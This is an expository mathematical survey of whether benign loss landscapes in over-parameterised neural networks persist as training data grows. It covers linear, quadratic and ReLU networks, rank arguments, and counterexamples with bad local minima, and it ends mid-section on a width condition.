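# Benign loss landscapes in over-parameterised neural networks, and whether they survive more data

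## What a benign loss landscape is, and what adding data could change

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called parameters. Training chooses parameters that make the network's outputs match a set of examples, usually by reducing the loss, a number that measures the mismatch, in small steps. For nearly all networks the loss is non-convex. Unlike a convex function, which is shaped like a single bowl, it may have several separate low places, some much worse than others, and a method that only steps downhill could end in a poor one. Sun, Li and colleagues (2020) trace this worry back to the 1980s in their mathematical survey, *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks*. They quote Minsky and Papert, who complained in the expanded edition of *Perceptrons* that their colleagues treated such traps as a minor nuisance.

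Yet large networks mostly train well. For example, in *An essay on optimization mystery of deep learning*, Golikov (2019) trained an image-recognition network on 4,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, and repeated the run with wider and wider layers. Training reached a global minimum of the error on those pictures, and wider networks took fewer steps to get there.

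Many theorems now explain parts of this success. Most show that harmful minima vanish or become harmless once a network has enough parameters, and the number needed usually depends on the size of the dataset. The conjecture is that these favourable properties persist as the dataset grows. Whether it is true depends on which property is meant and on what happens to the network as data are added.

### The loss, and the places where training can stop

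Four letters recur throughout: n is the number of training examples, d the number of coordinates in each input, m the number of neurons in a hidden layer (its width), and p the total number of parameters. Write θ for all p parameters together and f_θ(x) for the network's output on input x. The training loss is the average error on the examples,

F(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(y_i, f_θ(x_i)),

where ℓ is often the squared difference between the label y_i and the output. The population loss is the expected error over the whole distribution from which the examples come. It measures performance on new inputs, and it is what the training loss turns into when data are unlimited. In practice nobody can compute it, so, as E, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning*, explain, people estimate it on a separate test set.

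Most of the theory concerns networks of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, z, and then outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which is z if z is positive and zero otherwise. The neuron is on for an example when z is positive and off when z is negative. An activation region is a set of parameters within which no neuron switches on or off for any training example. The network behaves much more simply inside one region than across the whole parameter space.

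The loss landscape is the loss viewed as a surface over all settings of the parameters. *The Loss Landscape* (2023), a blog post on the metaphor, explains that position stands for parameter values, altitude for loss, and steepness for the gradient. It also raises a difficulty with the metaphor, which is that each batch of examples defines a different landscape. New data changes the landscape, and the question here is how.

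Gradient descent starts from random parameter values and repeats the step θ ← θ − η∇F(θ), where ∇F is the direction of steepest ascent and η a small step size. The stochastic version, which practitioners use, computes the gradient on a small random batch of examples each time. Either way, progress ceases where the gradient is zero. Such critical points come in several kinds:

- A global minimum is a point with the lowest loss anywhere.
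- A local minimum is a point with no lower loss in its immediate neighbourhood. It is bad if a lower loss exists elsewhere; papers also write "spurious" or "sub-optimal".
- A saddle point has zero gradient, but some direction from it leads downhill and another leads uphill.

Two toy losses from the survey by Sun and colleagues show the difference between a benign landscape and one with bad local minima. The first, (vw − 1)², with parameters v and w, is non-convex. At v = w = 0 its gradient is zero and its value is 1, but moving v and w in the same direction lowers it, so the origin is a saddle. Every minimum lies on the curve vw = 1, where the loss is 0. The second loss adds a ReLU, giving (1 − v·ReLU(w))². When w is negative, the ReLU outputs 0, so the loss is 1 for every v. That half-plane is flat, and each of its points counts as a bad local minimum.

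In theory, saddles are less of a danger than bad local minima. Golikov cites a theorem that gradient descent from a random start almost surely ends at a local minimum rather than a saddle. But he also cites specially built functions on which escaping a saddle can take time exponential in the number of dimensions.

A bad basin is a region that contains no global minimum and that no path can leave without raising the loss. Some papers use a slightly different notion, the spurious valley, which is a connected piece of the set of parameters with loss at most some level c that contains no global minimum. A bad minimum need not lie in a bad basin, because the loss around it may be flat. The points on a hillside terrace, for example, are local minima by the definition above, but a walker can cross the terrace on the level and then continue downhill, whereas leaving a hollow requires climbing.

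### Four strengths of "benign"

Authors call a landscape benign in at least four senses, here in roughly descending order of strength.

In the strongest sense, a benign loss landscape has no bad local minima, so any method that ends in a local minimum has solved the problem. The function (vw − 1)² is an example. Researchers first hoped that neural networks in general would have this property, but it does not hold in general for networks with non-linear neurons. Sun and colleagues review counterexamples in which bad local minima exist however wide the network is.

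In a weaker sense, a loss landscape is benign if it has no bad basins, even if it has bad local minima. Each bad local minimum then lies on a flat region, and some path leads from it to lower loss without the loss ever increasing along the way. Networks whose last hidden layer has at least n neurons have this property under mild conditions. Gradient descent may not follow such a path, though, because it stops where the gradient is zero, as it is on a perfectly flat region.

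An even weaker claim is that bad minima occupy only a small share of parameter space, measured by volume or by the number of activation regions. If that share is tiny, a random starting point will probably lie in a good region, but this doesn't establish where training will move the parameters.

In the weakest sense, a loss landscape is benign if gradient descent from a standard random start reaches a global minimum, whatever the rest of the surface looks like. In *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2018) proved this for very wide deep networks on any training set in which no two examples are identical. They showed that the landscape is almost convex in a sufficiently large neighbourhood of the random start.

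*Early alignment in two-layer networks training is a two-edged sword* (2024) proves that, on a regression problem that looks easy to fit, gradient descent on a ReLU network ends at a bad stationary point if the initial weights are small enough. The neurons align early in training, and from then on the whole network is equivalent to a single neuron. The threshold for the initial weights depends only on the training data, not on the number of neurons, so adding neurons doesn't help. The result is compatible with earlier proofs of global convergence in infinitely wide networks because those proofs assume either a differentiable activation or infinite data, which had looked like technicalities. Here the amount of data is one of the things that determine whether training succeeds, and, unusually, having plenty of it helps.

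All four senses leave out how long training takes. Sun and colleagues split the excess loss after training into two parts, one due to stopping before convergence and one due to converging to the wrong place. A theorem about the landscape's shape is relevant only to the second part. They also note that a lowest point may not exist. With the logistic loss common in classification, the loss can keep falling as the parameters go to infinity.

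### Over-parameterised relative to the data, or to the target

Practitioners call a network over-parameterised when it has more parameters (p) than training examples (n), roughly speaking, so that it can fit all the examples exactly. In *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, Cooper (2018) adopts that definition and proves that the global minima of such a network form a continuous surface rather than isolated points. E and colleagues give the dimension of this surface as p − n. By this formula, each new example adds one equation and removes one dimension of exact solutions, so the surface shrinks to dimension zero when n reaches p. When n exceeds p and the labels contain any noise, one expects no exact solution to remain.

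A short argument in the survey by Sun and colleagues shows why so many proofs need the spare parameters. Take the squared loss and let e be the list of the n errors, one per example. Let G be the table with p rows and n columns whose i-th column records how the output on example i responds to each parameter. The chain rule gives

∇F = (2/n) G e.

If the n columns of G are linearly independent, then G e = 0 only when e = 0, so any point with zero gradient fits the data perfectly. No bad minimum can occur where this condition holds. Once n exceeds p, however, n columns of length p cannot be independent, so the argument fails at every point. Bad minima may or may not exist in that case.

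Over-parameterisation can also be measured against the function the network has to learn. In a teacher-student experiment, a fixed network (the teacher, with k neurons) generates the labels, and a second network (the student, with m neurons) learns to imitate it. Such data are realisable, meaning that the student can reproduce every label exactly, however many examples there are, provided m is at least k. Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, call the student over-parameterised when m > k and point out that this departs from common usage, which compares parameters with data. They work with the population loss, so n does not appear in their equations. At m = k they find families of bad minima that trap gradient descent, and wider students reach the global minimum far more often.

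Adding data reduces a network's surplus over the data but not its surplus over the target. A network with 10,000 parameters and 5,000 examples loses its surplus over the data when the sample grows to 20,000. If the labels come from a teacher with five neurons and the student has eight, the student has three surplus neurons at either sample size. A theorem that needs surplus over the data therefore does not directly support a claim about large samples, while one that needs only surplus over the target might.

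### What happens to the surface, and four readings of the conjecture

Each new example changes the training loss by a simple rule. If F_n is the loss on n examples and ℓ_(n+1) the error on the next, then

F_(n+1) = (n F_n + ℓ_(n+1)) / (n + 1).

The first few training examples can change the loss surface a lot, but the ten-thousandth hardly changes it. As data is added, the surface approaches the population loss at a rate that depends on the functions involved. E and colleagues report that the largest gap between a sample average and the true expectation shrinks like 1/√n over the unit ball of Barron space, a class of functions well suited to two-layer networks. Over the much larger class of functions with bounded slope, the gap shrinks only like n^(−1/d), which is too slow to be useful when the dimension d is high.

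Where the gap between the training loss and the population loss does close over a whole region, the two have similar landscapes. If the population loss has a bad basin there, with a floor well above the global minimum and a rim well above the floor, the training loss will have one in the same place once the gap is small compared with both heights, and further data will not remove it. If the population loss has no bad basins, any that remain in the training loss must be shallow, with a depth of at most about twice the gap. A large dataset can therefore make the landscape look better or worse than a small one does, depending on whether the bad basins come from the sample or from the population loss.

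The network may also change when data is added, so the conjecture has four readings, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

1. The network stays fixed and n grows past p. Exact fitting generally becomes impossible, and theorems that rely on it no longer apply. Trouble can set in sooner. In an experiment in *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* (2025), training reached zero loss almost every time with up to 2,900 examples and almost never with 3,100 or more, although networks that fit all the examples still existed on the far side of the threshold.

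2. The network grows along with n. This keeps the hypotheses of the theorems true, at a price that depends on the theorem. Golikov discusses one, by Du and colleagues, that requires a width of order n⁶. Doubling the data then multiplies the required width by 64.

3. The network is larger than the target needs, and data are unlimited. The surface in question is the population loss, and exact fitting is possible by assumption whenever the data are realisable.

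4. Only the path that training takes stays benign. The surface may be full of traps elsewhere. Liu, Zhu and Belkin conjecture, in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* (2020), that many large systems behave along this path as if they were over-parameterised. Bu, Xu and Mao (2026), in *Convex Dominance in Deep Learning I*, provide recent measurements in the same spirit: across a range of tasks, models and training methods, the loss behaved after a short initial period much as a convex function's would.

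The claim that the landscape stays benign is hardest to meet when the network is fixed, which is also the natural case for someone who trains a given model on ever more text or images. The claim is easiest to defend in theory when the network grows with the data, but at a width of n⁶ this case is the least like the networks people build.

It is hard to find a published claim that favourable landscapes survive as the dataset grows, and the closest candidates fall short of one. Liao and Poggio (2017), in *Landscape of the Empirical Risk of Overparametrized Deep Networks*, conjectured that the surface might simply be a collection of basins, each of which reaches a flat global minimum. They limited the conjecture to over-parameterised networks, so it does not cover a dataset that outgrows the network. Sun and colleagues turned several experimental findings into formal conjectures. One is that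 two-dimensional slices through the landscape have no bad basins once the width passes a threshold, but it does not specify how the threshold depends on the dataset size n. Golikov presents a proof for linear networks, but notes in a footnote that its key step assumes a finite dataset and that the extension to a general data distribution is not obvious.

The claim is more often assumed than stated, usually as part of a broader assumption that training works. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) describe as "common but rarely examined" the belief that a trained model actually satisfies its objective. They argue that this belief is false under realistic conditions, partly because optimisation is imperfect. Some proposals for safe AI explicitly depend on it. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues (2026) propose training a system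 whose answers approach the correct Bayesian probabilities given a fixed dataset. Their proof that the system will rarely be overconfident assumes that training converges to this target. An earlier paper from the same programme, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), comes close to the reading in which network and data grow together. It claims that a larger network will always improve the result, because the training data are synthetic and so never run out. That removes the limit set by scarce data, but a larger network trained on more data could still settle in a bad minimum. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, treats convergence as an open question. Some guarantees about overseeing AI systems hold only if training converges well enough, and the agenda includes the question of whether theory could detect that a model is at a local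 minimum.

### Two data points, then a hundred more

A network small enough to solve by hand shows how these properties come apart. Let the input x be a single number and take

f(x) = Σ a_j ReLU(w_j x), with j running from 1 to m,

without biases (the constants that would shift each neuron's switching point away from zero). It has p = 2m parameters. The training set consists of two points (x, y), namely (1, 1) and (−1, 2), and the loss is half the sum of the squared errors.

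A neuron with positive w_j is on at x = 1 and off at x = −1. For negative w_j it is the other way round. Let A be the sum of a_j w_j over the neurons with positive weight, and B the sum of a_j |w_j| over those with negative weight. Then f(1) = A and f(−1) = B, and the loss is

½(A − 1)² + ½(B − 2)².

If all the w_j are positive, B is always 0 and the lowest possible loss is 2, at A = 1. If all are negative, A is always 0 and the lowest loss is ½. If the signs are mixed, A and B can take any values and the lowest loss is 0. The parameter settings that attain 2 or ½ in the one-sided cases are bad local minima, because a small enough change doesn't flip the sign of any w_j. The mixed regions have no bad local minima, because setting the derivatives with respect to the a_j to zero forces A = 1 and B = 2, where the loss is 0.

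Each w_j has two possible signs, so there are 2^m sign patterns, and for m of at least 2 exactly two of them are bad. Their share is 2^(1−m): one half for two neurons, 1/512 for ten. If the starting weights are positive or negative with equal probability, this is also the chance of starting in a bad region. (Points with some w_j exactly 0 lie on the borders between regions, and the count leaves them aside.)

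With two neurons, half the patterns are bad, but the landscape has no bad basin. From a minimum with both weights positive and a loss of 2, the network can reach a loss of 0 without the loss ever rising. First, w_2 shrinks to 0 while the first neuron adjusts to fit x = 1 alone, which keeps the loss at 2. The second neuron now contributes nothing, so a_2 can change to 1 without affecting the loss. The loss then falls to 0 as w_2 turns negative. A single neuron can't do this from its minimum at loss 2, because it would have to pass through w = 0, where the network outputs 0 and the loss is 2½.

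The share of bad patterns also differs from the failure rate of gradient descent, because gradient descent can fail from a good pattern. Suppose the two neurons start at w = (1, −1) and a = (−3, 2), which is a good, mixed pattern. The second neuron already fits its point. The first has an output weight of the wrong sign, and gradient descent with very small steps shrinks w_1 to 0 before it can correct the sign of a_1. The neuron then stays on the border, and the loss never gets below ½.

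If we add a hundred noisy points on both sides of zero, the network cannot reach zero loss for any m. Its graph is always two straight rays from the origin, one with slope A to the right and one rising at rate B to the left, and the noisy points do not all lie on them. Even without the added points, p > n does not guarantee that zero loss is possible. For example, a network with ten neurons and twenty parameters cannot fit the two points (1, 1) and (2, 5).

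The bad patterns are the same two as before. Mixed signs still allow both rays to take their best slopes, which gives the new, positive global minimum. With all weights positive the left-hand ray stays flat, and the extra loss is

½ (Σ |x| y)² / Σ x², summed over the points with negative x,

which is positive unless the best slope on that side happens to be exactly zero. For the original two points the formula gives 2, as it should. The mirror-image expression covers the all-negative pattern. As examples accumulate, this extra loss per example tends to a constant, so more data neither removes the two traps nor flattens them. With ten neurons the bad share is 1/512 at n = 2 and 1/512 at n = 102, although n has gone from a tenth of p to about five times p. Exact fitting and the absence of bad minima are therefore different properties, and a network can lose the first while the second, in the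 sense of a small share, does not change at all.

The example is simple because its neurons have no biases. A neuron without a bias has only two on-off patterns on one-dimensional inputs, however many data points there are. Adding a bias gives it 2n patterns on n distinct inputs. The number of activation regions then grows with each new data point, and the share of bad regions must be recalculated.

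## Linear networks and networks with quadratic activation

The conjecture is closest to being proved for two kinds of network that practitioners rarely use. Neurons in a linear network only form weighted sums, while those in a network with quadratic activation also square them. For both kinds, a width that depends on the number of inputs, not the number of examples, is enough to rule out bad basins. Under stricter conditions, it also rules out bad local minima.

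### Linear networks

A linear network with L layers of weights computes

f(x) = W_L ⋯ W_2 W_1 x,

where each W is a matrix. Multiplied together, the matrices give a single matrix A, so the network can represent only linear functions, however deep it is. The usual losses are convex in A. They are not convex in the separate matrices, as the toy loss (vw − 1)² showed, so bad minima are conceivable.

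In 1989 Baldi and Hornik proved that linear networks with one hidden layer have no poor local minima under the squared loss, given conditions suited to an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input through a narrow middle layer. They conjectured the same for deeper linear networks, and Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved it for any depth and any widths. Let X be the d × n matrix of inputs and Y the q × n matrix of labels, where q is the number of outputs. Kawaguchi requires that q be at most d, that XXᵀ and XYᵀ have full rank, and that YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹XYᵀ have q distinct eigenvalues. Sun and colleagues report that Lu and Kawaguchi later needed only that X and Y have full row rank, which means that no input coordinate is an exact linear combination of the others across the whole dataset, and likewise for the labels.

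The number of examples affects the theorem only through this rank condition. X needs at least d examples to have full row rank, and with that many it usually does, unless some coordinates are redundant. Once the condition holds, further examples cannot break it, because adding a column to a matrix never lowers its rank. More data therefore helps to satisfy the theorem's hypothesis.

Other results need no condition on the data. Laurent and von Brecht (2017), in *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss*, allow any dataset and any convex differentiable loss if every hidden layer is at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output layers. A classifier with ten classes meets this condition if each hidden layer has at least ten neurons. For the squared loss, Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna (2018), in *Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes*, show that linear networks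 of any depth and width have no spurious valleys for any data distribution.

Laurent and von Brecht's proof is short enough to give for two layers. Suppose the hidden layer has m ≥ d neurons. Let g(A) be the loss as a function of A = W_2W_1, and let G be the gradient of g at A. At a local minimum the derivatives with respect to both weight matrices vanish, so

W_2ᵀG = 0 and GW_1ᵀ = 0.

If W_1 has rank d, then GW_1ᵀ = 0 implies G = 0, and because g is convex, A is a global minimum. If W_1 has lower rank, there is a nonzero vector u with uᵀW_1 = 0, so the combination of hidden neurons with coefficients u outputs zero for every input. Changing W_2 to W_2 + δwuᵀ, for any vector w and any small nonzero δ, therefore leaves A unchanged. The new point has the same loss and lies close to the old one, so it is also a local minimum and its derivatives are also zero. Subtracting W_2ᵀG = 0 from (W_2 +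 δwuᵀ)ᵀG = 0 gives δu(wᵀG) = 0 for every w, so again G = 0. Transposing all the matrices gives the case in which the hidden layer is at least as wide as the output.

This argument does not depend on n. It requires only that g be convex and differentiable, so g can be either the training loss or the population loss. It does not need the finite dataset that Golikov's version of the proof assumed, and *Notes on Deep Learning Theory* (2020) states the theorem directly for the expected loss.

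A linear network with 100 inputs, one hidden neuron and one output has 101 parameters. With noisy labels, it generally cannot fit more than 100 examples exactly. But even with a million examples, about ten thousand times the number of parameters, every local minimum is still the ordinary least-squares fit, so the landscape is benign in the strongest sense.

The theorem has limits even among linear networks. If a hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output, A must have low rank. The set of such matrices is not convex, because the average of two of them can have higher rank. *Pure and Spurious Critical Points* (Trager, Kohn and Bruna, 2019) shows that the squared loss has no bad minima on this set only because of the set's special geometry, and that other smooth convex losses can have many. The theorem also requires the loss to be differentiable. Laurent and von Brecht construct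 a convex loss with a kink for which a two-layer linear network has a bad local minimum.

### Flat saddle points in deeper linear networks

Kawaguchi proves that with one hidden layer, every saddle point has a direction along which the loss curves downwards, but with two or more hidden layers, some saddle points have no such direction.

The simplest case is the loss (uvw − 1)², which adds a third factor to the earlier toy example. At u = v = w = 0, the loss is 1 and all its first and second derivatives are zero. Raising each parameter to 0.1 lowers the loss only to 0.998, whereas the same change lowers the two-factor loss to 0.980. Gradient descent that starts near such a point is therefore very slow at first.

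In any linear network with three or more weight matrices, the second derivatives of the loss at the all-zero point vanish for every dataset, however large, because a small change to the weights affects the output only at third order or higher. Kawaguchi left open how to deal efficiently with saddles where the second derivatives vanish in general deep models.

Kawaguchi also extended the theorem to deep ReLU networks, but only by assuming that neurons switch on and off at random, independently of the inputs and weights. Real ReLU neurons do not behave this way, so the extension is weak evidence about them. *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks* (2018) includes a similar theorem for wide linear networks, but its main result is that a slight bend in the activation can be enough to create bad minima.

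### Quadratic activation

A network with one hidden layer of squaring neurons computes

f(x) = Σ a_j (w_j·x)² = xᵀAx, where A = Σ a_j w_j w_jᵀ.

A is a symmetric d × d matrix with d(d + 1)/2 independent entries. The output is linear in A, so a convex loss is again convex in A. The width m limits the rank of A to at most m. If the output weights a_j are all positive, A is also positive semidefinite, meaning that xᵀAx is never negative.

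Du and Lee (2018), in *On the Power of Over-parametrization in Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation*, fix all the output weights at 1 and train only the hidden weights. They prove that if m ≥ d, there are no bad local minima, and every saddle point has a direction of downward curvature. This holds for any dataset of any size and any convex, twice differentiable loss.

The reason is much the same as in the linear case. Let W be the matrix whose rows are the w_j, and S the gradient of the loss with respect to A. At a local minimum WS = 0. If W has rank d, then S = 0 and A is optimal. Otherwise there is a unit vector u with uᵀW = 0. Adding εuvᵀ to W then changes A by exactly ε²vvᵀ, the same change as adding a neuron with weights εv. At a local minimum this cannot lower the loss for small ε, so vᵀSv ≥ 0 for every v. Together with WS = 0, this is the condition for A to minimise a convex loss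 over all positive semidefinite matrices. Spare neurons remove bad minima because they can act as a new neuron in any direction, and if no single direction lowers the loss, convexity ensures that no larger change will.

Du and Lee generalised a result from *Theoretical insights into the optimization landscape of over-parameterized shallow neural networks* (Soltanolkotabi, Javanmard and Lee, 2017). The earlier paper used the squared loss and fixed output weights, at least d positive and at least d negative, which requires m ≥ 2d and allows A to be any symmetric matrix. Soltanolkotabi et al. also found no bad minima for datasets of any size. They proved that for almost all inputs the lowest loss is zero, even with arbitrary labels, as long as n is between d and a constant times d². For n far beyond that range, an exact fit to arbitrary labels is impossible because A has only d(d + 1)/2 free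 entries to satisfy n equations, but there are still no bad minima.

### How many neurons a growing dataset requires

Du and Lee have another condition for networks with fewer than d neurons, namely

m(m + 1)/2 > n,

which holds whenever m is at least √(2n). In this case they first add a tiny random term to the loss, and the theorem concerns the altered loss. Its lowest point is almost as good as that of the original.

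The argument about idle neurons works whenever W has rank below m, so the proof only has to rule out local minima at which W has full rank m. It does this by counting dimensions. At such a minimum, the altered gradient matrix must send at least m independent directions to zero, which imposes m(m + 1)/2 constraints on a symmetric matrix. The n examples can shift the matrix in at most n independent ways. If n is smaller than m(m + 1)/2, the constraints can all hold only for exceptional values of the random term, which have probability zero.

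With d = 100 inputs and 1,000 examples, 44 neurons are too few, because 44 × 45/2 = 990, but 45 are enough, because 45 × 46/2 = 1,035. The required number of neurons grows with the dataset until it reaches d, where the theorem for m ≥ d applies.

| Examples (n) | Neurons that suffice (m) | Hidden weights (100m) | Weights per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 45 | 4,500 | 4.5 |
| 2,000 | 63 | 6,300 | 3.2 |
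| 4,000 | 89 | 8,900 | 2.2 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.01 |

Without the ceiling, a million examples would require 1,414 neurons. The required width stops growing at 100 because a matrix with 100 rows cannot have a rank above 100. With 100 or more neurons, only the sign of A is restricted.

A network that stays below the ceiling has no such protection. With 45 neurons, the guarantee lapses at the 1,035th example. Nor is this merely a gap in the proof technique, at least when training also adjusts the output weights. For such networks Venturi and colleagues prove that at any width up to d − 1 some data distribution produces arbitrarily bad spurious valleys. These valleys belong to the population loss, so more data would not remove them. For quadratic networks, then, the conjecture is true from width d upwards and can fail below it. (With only a single neuron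 the problem is known as phase retrieval, and the answer depends on the size of the sample in another way.)

### Training the output weights too

Practitioners normally train both layers, which weakens the result. Arjevani, Bruna and colleagues (2025), in *Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks*, prove that the landscape then has no spurious valleys if m ≥ d, for any smooth convex loss. Venturi and colleagues had needed 2d + 1 neurons. But bad local minima exist at every width, even with unlimited data. For example, if the target is positive everywhere, every w_j is zero and every a_j is negative, the network outputs 0. Any small change to the parameters leaves the output zero or negative, and so no closer to the target, which makes the point a bad local minimum. It does not lie in a bad basin, because the a_j can change sign without changing the loss while the w_j are zero.

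Gradient descent may nevertheless fail to make that change. With infinitely small steps, it keeps a_j² − ½|w_j|² constant for each neuron. If this quantity is positive, a_j can never reach zero, so it keeps its sign. Arjevani and colleagues show that training either diverges or ends at a bad minimum when every output weight starts with the wrong sign and cannot change it. Such starting points fill a region of positive volume, so the failure is possible in practice, but it becomes less likely as the network gets wider. If each sign is set by a fair coin toss, all m are wrong with probability 2⁻ᵐ, regardless of n.

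### Intrinsic dimension, and why ReLU networks differ

Venturi and colleagues explain what linear and quadratic networks have in common. They define the upper intrinsic dimension of an activation, with respect to the input distribution, as the number of linearly independent functions that a single neuron can produce as its weights vary. For a linear neuron it is d, the input dimension. For a squaring neuron it is at most d(d + 1)/2, or 5,050 when d = 100. Their main theorem is that, for any convex loss, a network with one hidden layer has no spurious valleys if its width is at least the upper intrinsic dimension.

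The idea is to build a path on which the loss never rises. If the neurons already span all the available functions, adjusting the output weights is a convex problem, and a straight line leads to the global minimum. If they do not, a network of this width has a redundant neuron. The other neurons can take over its contribution while its output weight goes to zero, and its hidden weights can then move freely until it produces a missing function, all without changing the loss. Repeating this step eventually gives neurons that span all the available functions. Venturi and colleagues state that their work does not describe how gradient descent performs.

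The intrinsic dimension is finite if the activation is polynomial or the dataset is finite. On a dataset of n examples, a function amounts to a list of n outputs, so the dimension cannot exceed n. This gives the theorem that n neurons suffice for any continuous activation, but the required width grows with every example. For ReLU neurons with at least two inputs that vary continuously, the dimension is infinite, so the required width has no upper limit as the dataset grows. The two-ray network in the previous section had an intrinsic dimension of only 2 because, with one input and no biases, each of its neurons was a multiple of one of two functions.

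For ReLU networks with two or more inputs, Venturi and colleagues prove that at any width m, some data distribution creates arbitrarily deep spurious valleys. They also show that if the hidden weights start at random and the target is regular enough, then with high probability there is a path along which the loss never increases and ends within roughly 1/m of the lowest possible value. Bad valleys can still exist, but mostly where the loss is already low. This bound does not depend on the number of examples. However, the path adjusts only the output weights, which in practice usually gives worse results than training both layers.

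Soltanolkotabi and colleagues tested networks with softplus activation, a smooth approximation to ReLU, on 100 examples with ten inputs and labels from a teacher network. They counted a landscape as free of bad minima if gradient descent succeeded from all ten random starts. A fitted curve put the halfway point at 11.4 neurons, or about 114 hidden weights, and every run succeeded with 13 or more neurons. These networks had modestly more hidden weights than examples, but the experiment did not vary the number of examples, so it does not show whether the threshold would level off with more data, as it does for quadratic networks.

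Polynomial activations are easy to analyse because they limit the functions a network can represent, but this limit also makes them unsuitable for most uses. E and colleagues recount that two-layer networks can approximate any continuous function if the activation is not a polynomial. A quadratic network with 100 inputs can represent only quadratic functions, and neurons beyond the hundredth add no new ones. Because of this limit, its landscape can stay benign for any n, but the network cannot use a larger dataset to learn anything more complicated.

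Du and Lee note that stacked quadratic layers can approximate networks with other activations, but their theorems cover only a single hidden layer. Each additional quadratic layer doubles the degree of the polynomial, and the intrinsic dimension grows roughly like the input dimension raised to that degree. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 input coordinates, 3,072 quadratic neurons are enough to rule out spurious valleys. If the neurons compute fourth powers instead, the general theorem requires about 3.7 trillion.

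## Networks with at least as many neurons as training examples

For most activations in practical use, the theorems that rule out bad basins require a width that grows with the number of training examples. Most of these theorems rest on one observation from linear algebra, and for more than twenty years researchers believed it proved more than it does.

### The rank argument

Suppose a network with one hidden layer of m neurons is trained on n examples. Let Z be the m × n matrix whose i-th column contains the neurons' outputs on example i. If v is the vector of output weights, the predictions are vᵀZ. The argument for the squared loss has three steps.

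1. While the hidden weights stay fixed, the loss is a convex function of v.
2. If the n columns of Z are linearly independent, which requires m ≥ n, then vᵀZ = y has a solution for any list of labels y. The lowest loss that v alone can reach is therefore 0.
3. At a critical point the derivative with respect to v is zero, and a convex function is at its minimum wherever its derivative is zero. So the loss at that point is 0.

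This is the earlier argument about the table G, restricted to the output weights. It needs n neurons rather than just n parameters, but its condition is easier to check. The columns of Z are dependent if, for instance, all hidden weights are zero, because every example then produces the same hidden outputs. With an analytic activation such as the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), the determinant of an n × n block of Z is an analytic function of the hidden weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero, so a single setting with independent columns proves that almost all settings have them.

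Nguyen and Hein (2017), in *The Loss Surface of Deep and Wide Neural Networks*, trace the argument back to Gori and Tesi, who studied multilayer networks in 1992. Their result is easy to apply only when the inputs are linearly independent, which limits the dataset to d + 1 examples. In 1995 Yu and Chen moved the condition from the inputs to the hidden layer. They claimed that a network with one hidden layer of at least n sigmoid neurons has no bad local minima.

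Nguyen and Hein extended the argument to deep networks in which some hidden layer has at least n − 1 neurons, with the biases of the next layer standing in for the missing neuron. If the outputs of the wide layer are independent, then at a critical point the error signal that reaches the next layer is zero for every example. When the activation is strictly increasing and the later weight matrices have full column rank, the signal must also be zero at each successive layer up to the output, where a zero signal means a perfect fit. The rank condition means that the later layers cannot widen towards the output.

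The remaining critical points are those at which the outputs of the wide layer are dependent. Nguyen and Hein's main theorem covers them by assuming that they are non-degenerate, meaning that the loss's matrix of second derivatives is invertible when taken over a set of parameters that includes those of the next layer. This assumption fails if the wide layer has n or more neurons. Each neuron in the next layer then has at least n + 1 incoming parameters, counting its bias, but only n examples constrain them. Some combination of these parameters can change without affecting any output, so the loss is flat in that direction and the point is degenerate. The main theorem therefore applies only at a width of exactly n − 1, although the argument for independent outputs also works at greater widths.

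### The gap in the early proof

Sun and colleagues found an error in Yu and Chen's proof. Yu and Chen showed that from any point, an arbitrarily small change to the parameters leads to a point from which the loss falls steadily to a global minimum. They concluded that no bad local minimum exists. But the small change may raise the loss, in which case the starting point can still be a local minimum.

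The survey's example is (1 − vφ(w))² with φ(w) = −(w − 1)²/8. At v = w = 1 the loss is 1. While v is positive, vφ(w) is zero or negative, so no nearby point has a loss below 1. If w moves to 1.1, the loss rises to about 1.0025, and lowering v to −800 then steadily reduces it to 0. The point (1, 1) is therefore a bad local minimum even though it has the property that Yu and Chen proved.

Yu and Chen's proof is flawed, and its conclusion is also false. Ding, Li and Sun (2019) gave a counterexample in *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations*. A year later, *Notes on Deep Learning Theory* still presented Yu and Chen's argument with its original conclusion.

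### Bad local minima at any width

Three data points are enough to show the problem. Suppose the inputs are −1, 0 and 1, with labels 0, 3 and 0, and the network has m softplus neurons with biases. Softplus curves upwards everywhere, so if all the output weights are positive, the network's graph can only curve upwards or be flat. The labels form a peak, and the best such fit is the horizontal line at height 1, with a loss of (1 + 4 + 1)/3 = 2. The network produces this line when all its hidden weights are zero and its output weights and biases make the output 1. A small enough change leaves the output weights positive, so it cannot lower the loss. This point is therefore a local minimum for every m, and it is a bad one when m is at least three, because the network can then fit the labels exactly elsewhere.

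More data does not always remove a bad local minimum. Suppose the inputs lie symmetrically around 0, between −1 and 1, and the labels follow the arch 1 − x². The horizontal line at the average label is then a bad local minimum whenever there are at least three examples and the width is at least two. Its loss is the variance of the labels, which does not shrink as the number of examples grows.

Ding and colleagues' general theorem covers networks of any depth and any width, provided that the last hidden layer has at least two neurons. The activation needs only one point near which it is smooth and at which its value, slope and curvature are all non-zero. Sigmoid, softplus and most other smooth activations qualify. For almost any inputs, some choice of labels then produces a bad local minimum, as long as

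n > d²/2 + 3d/2.

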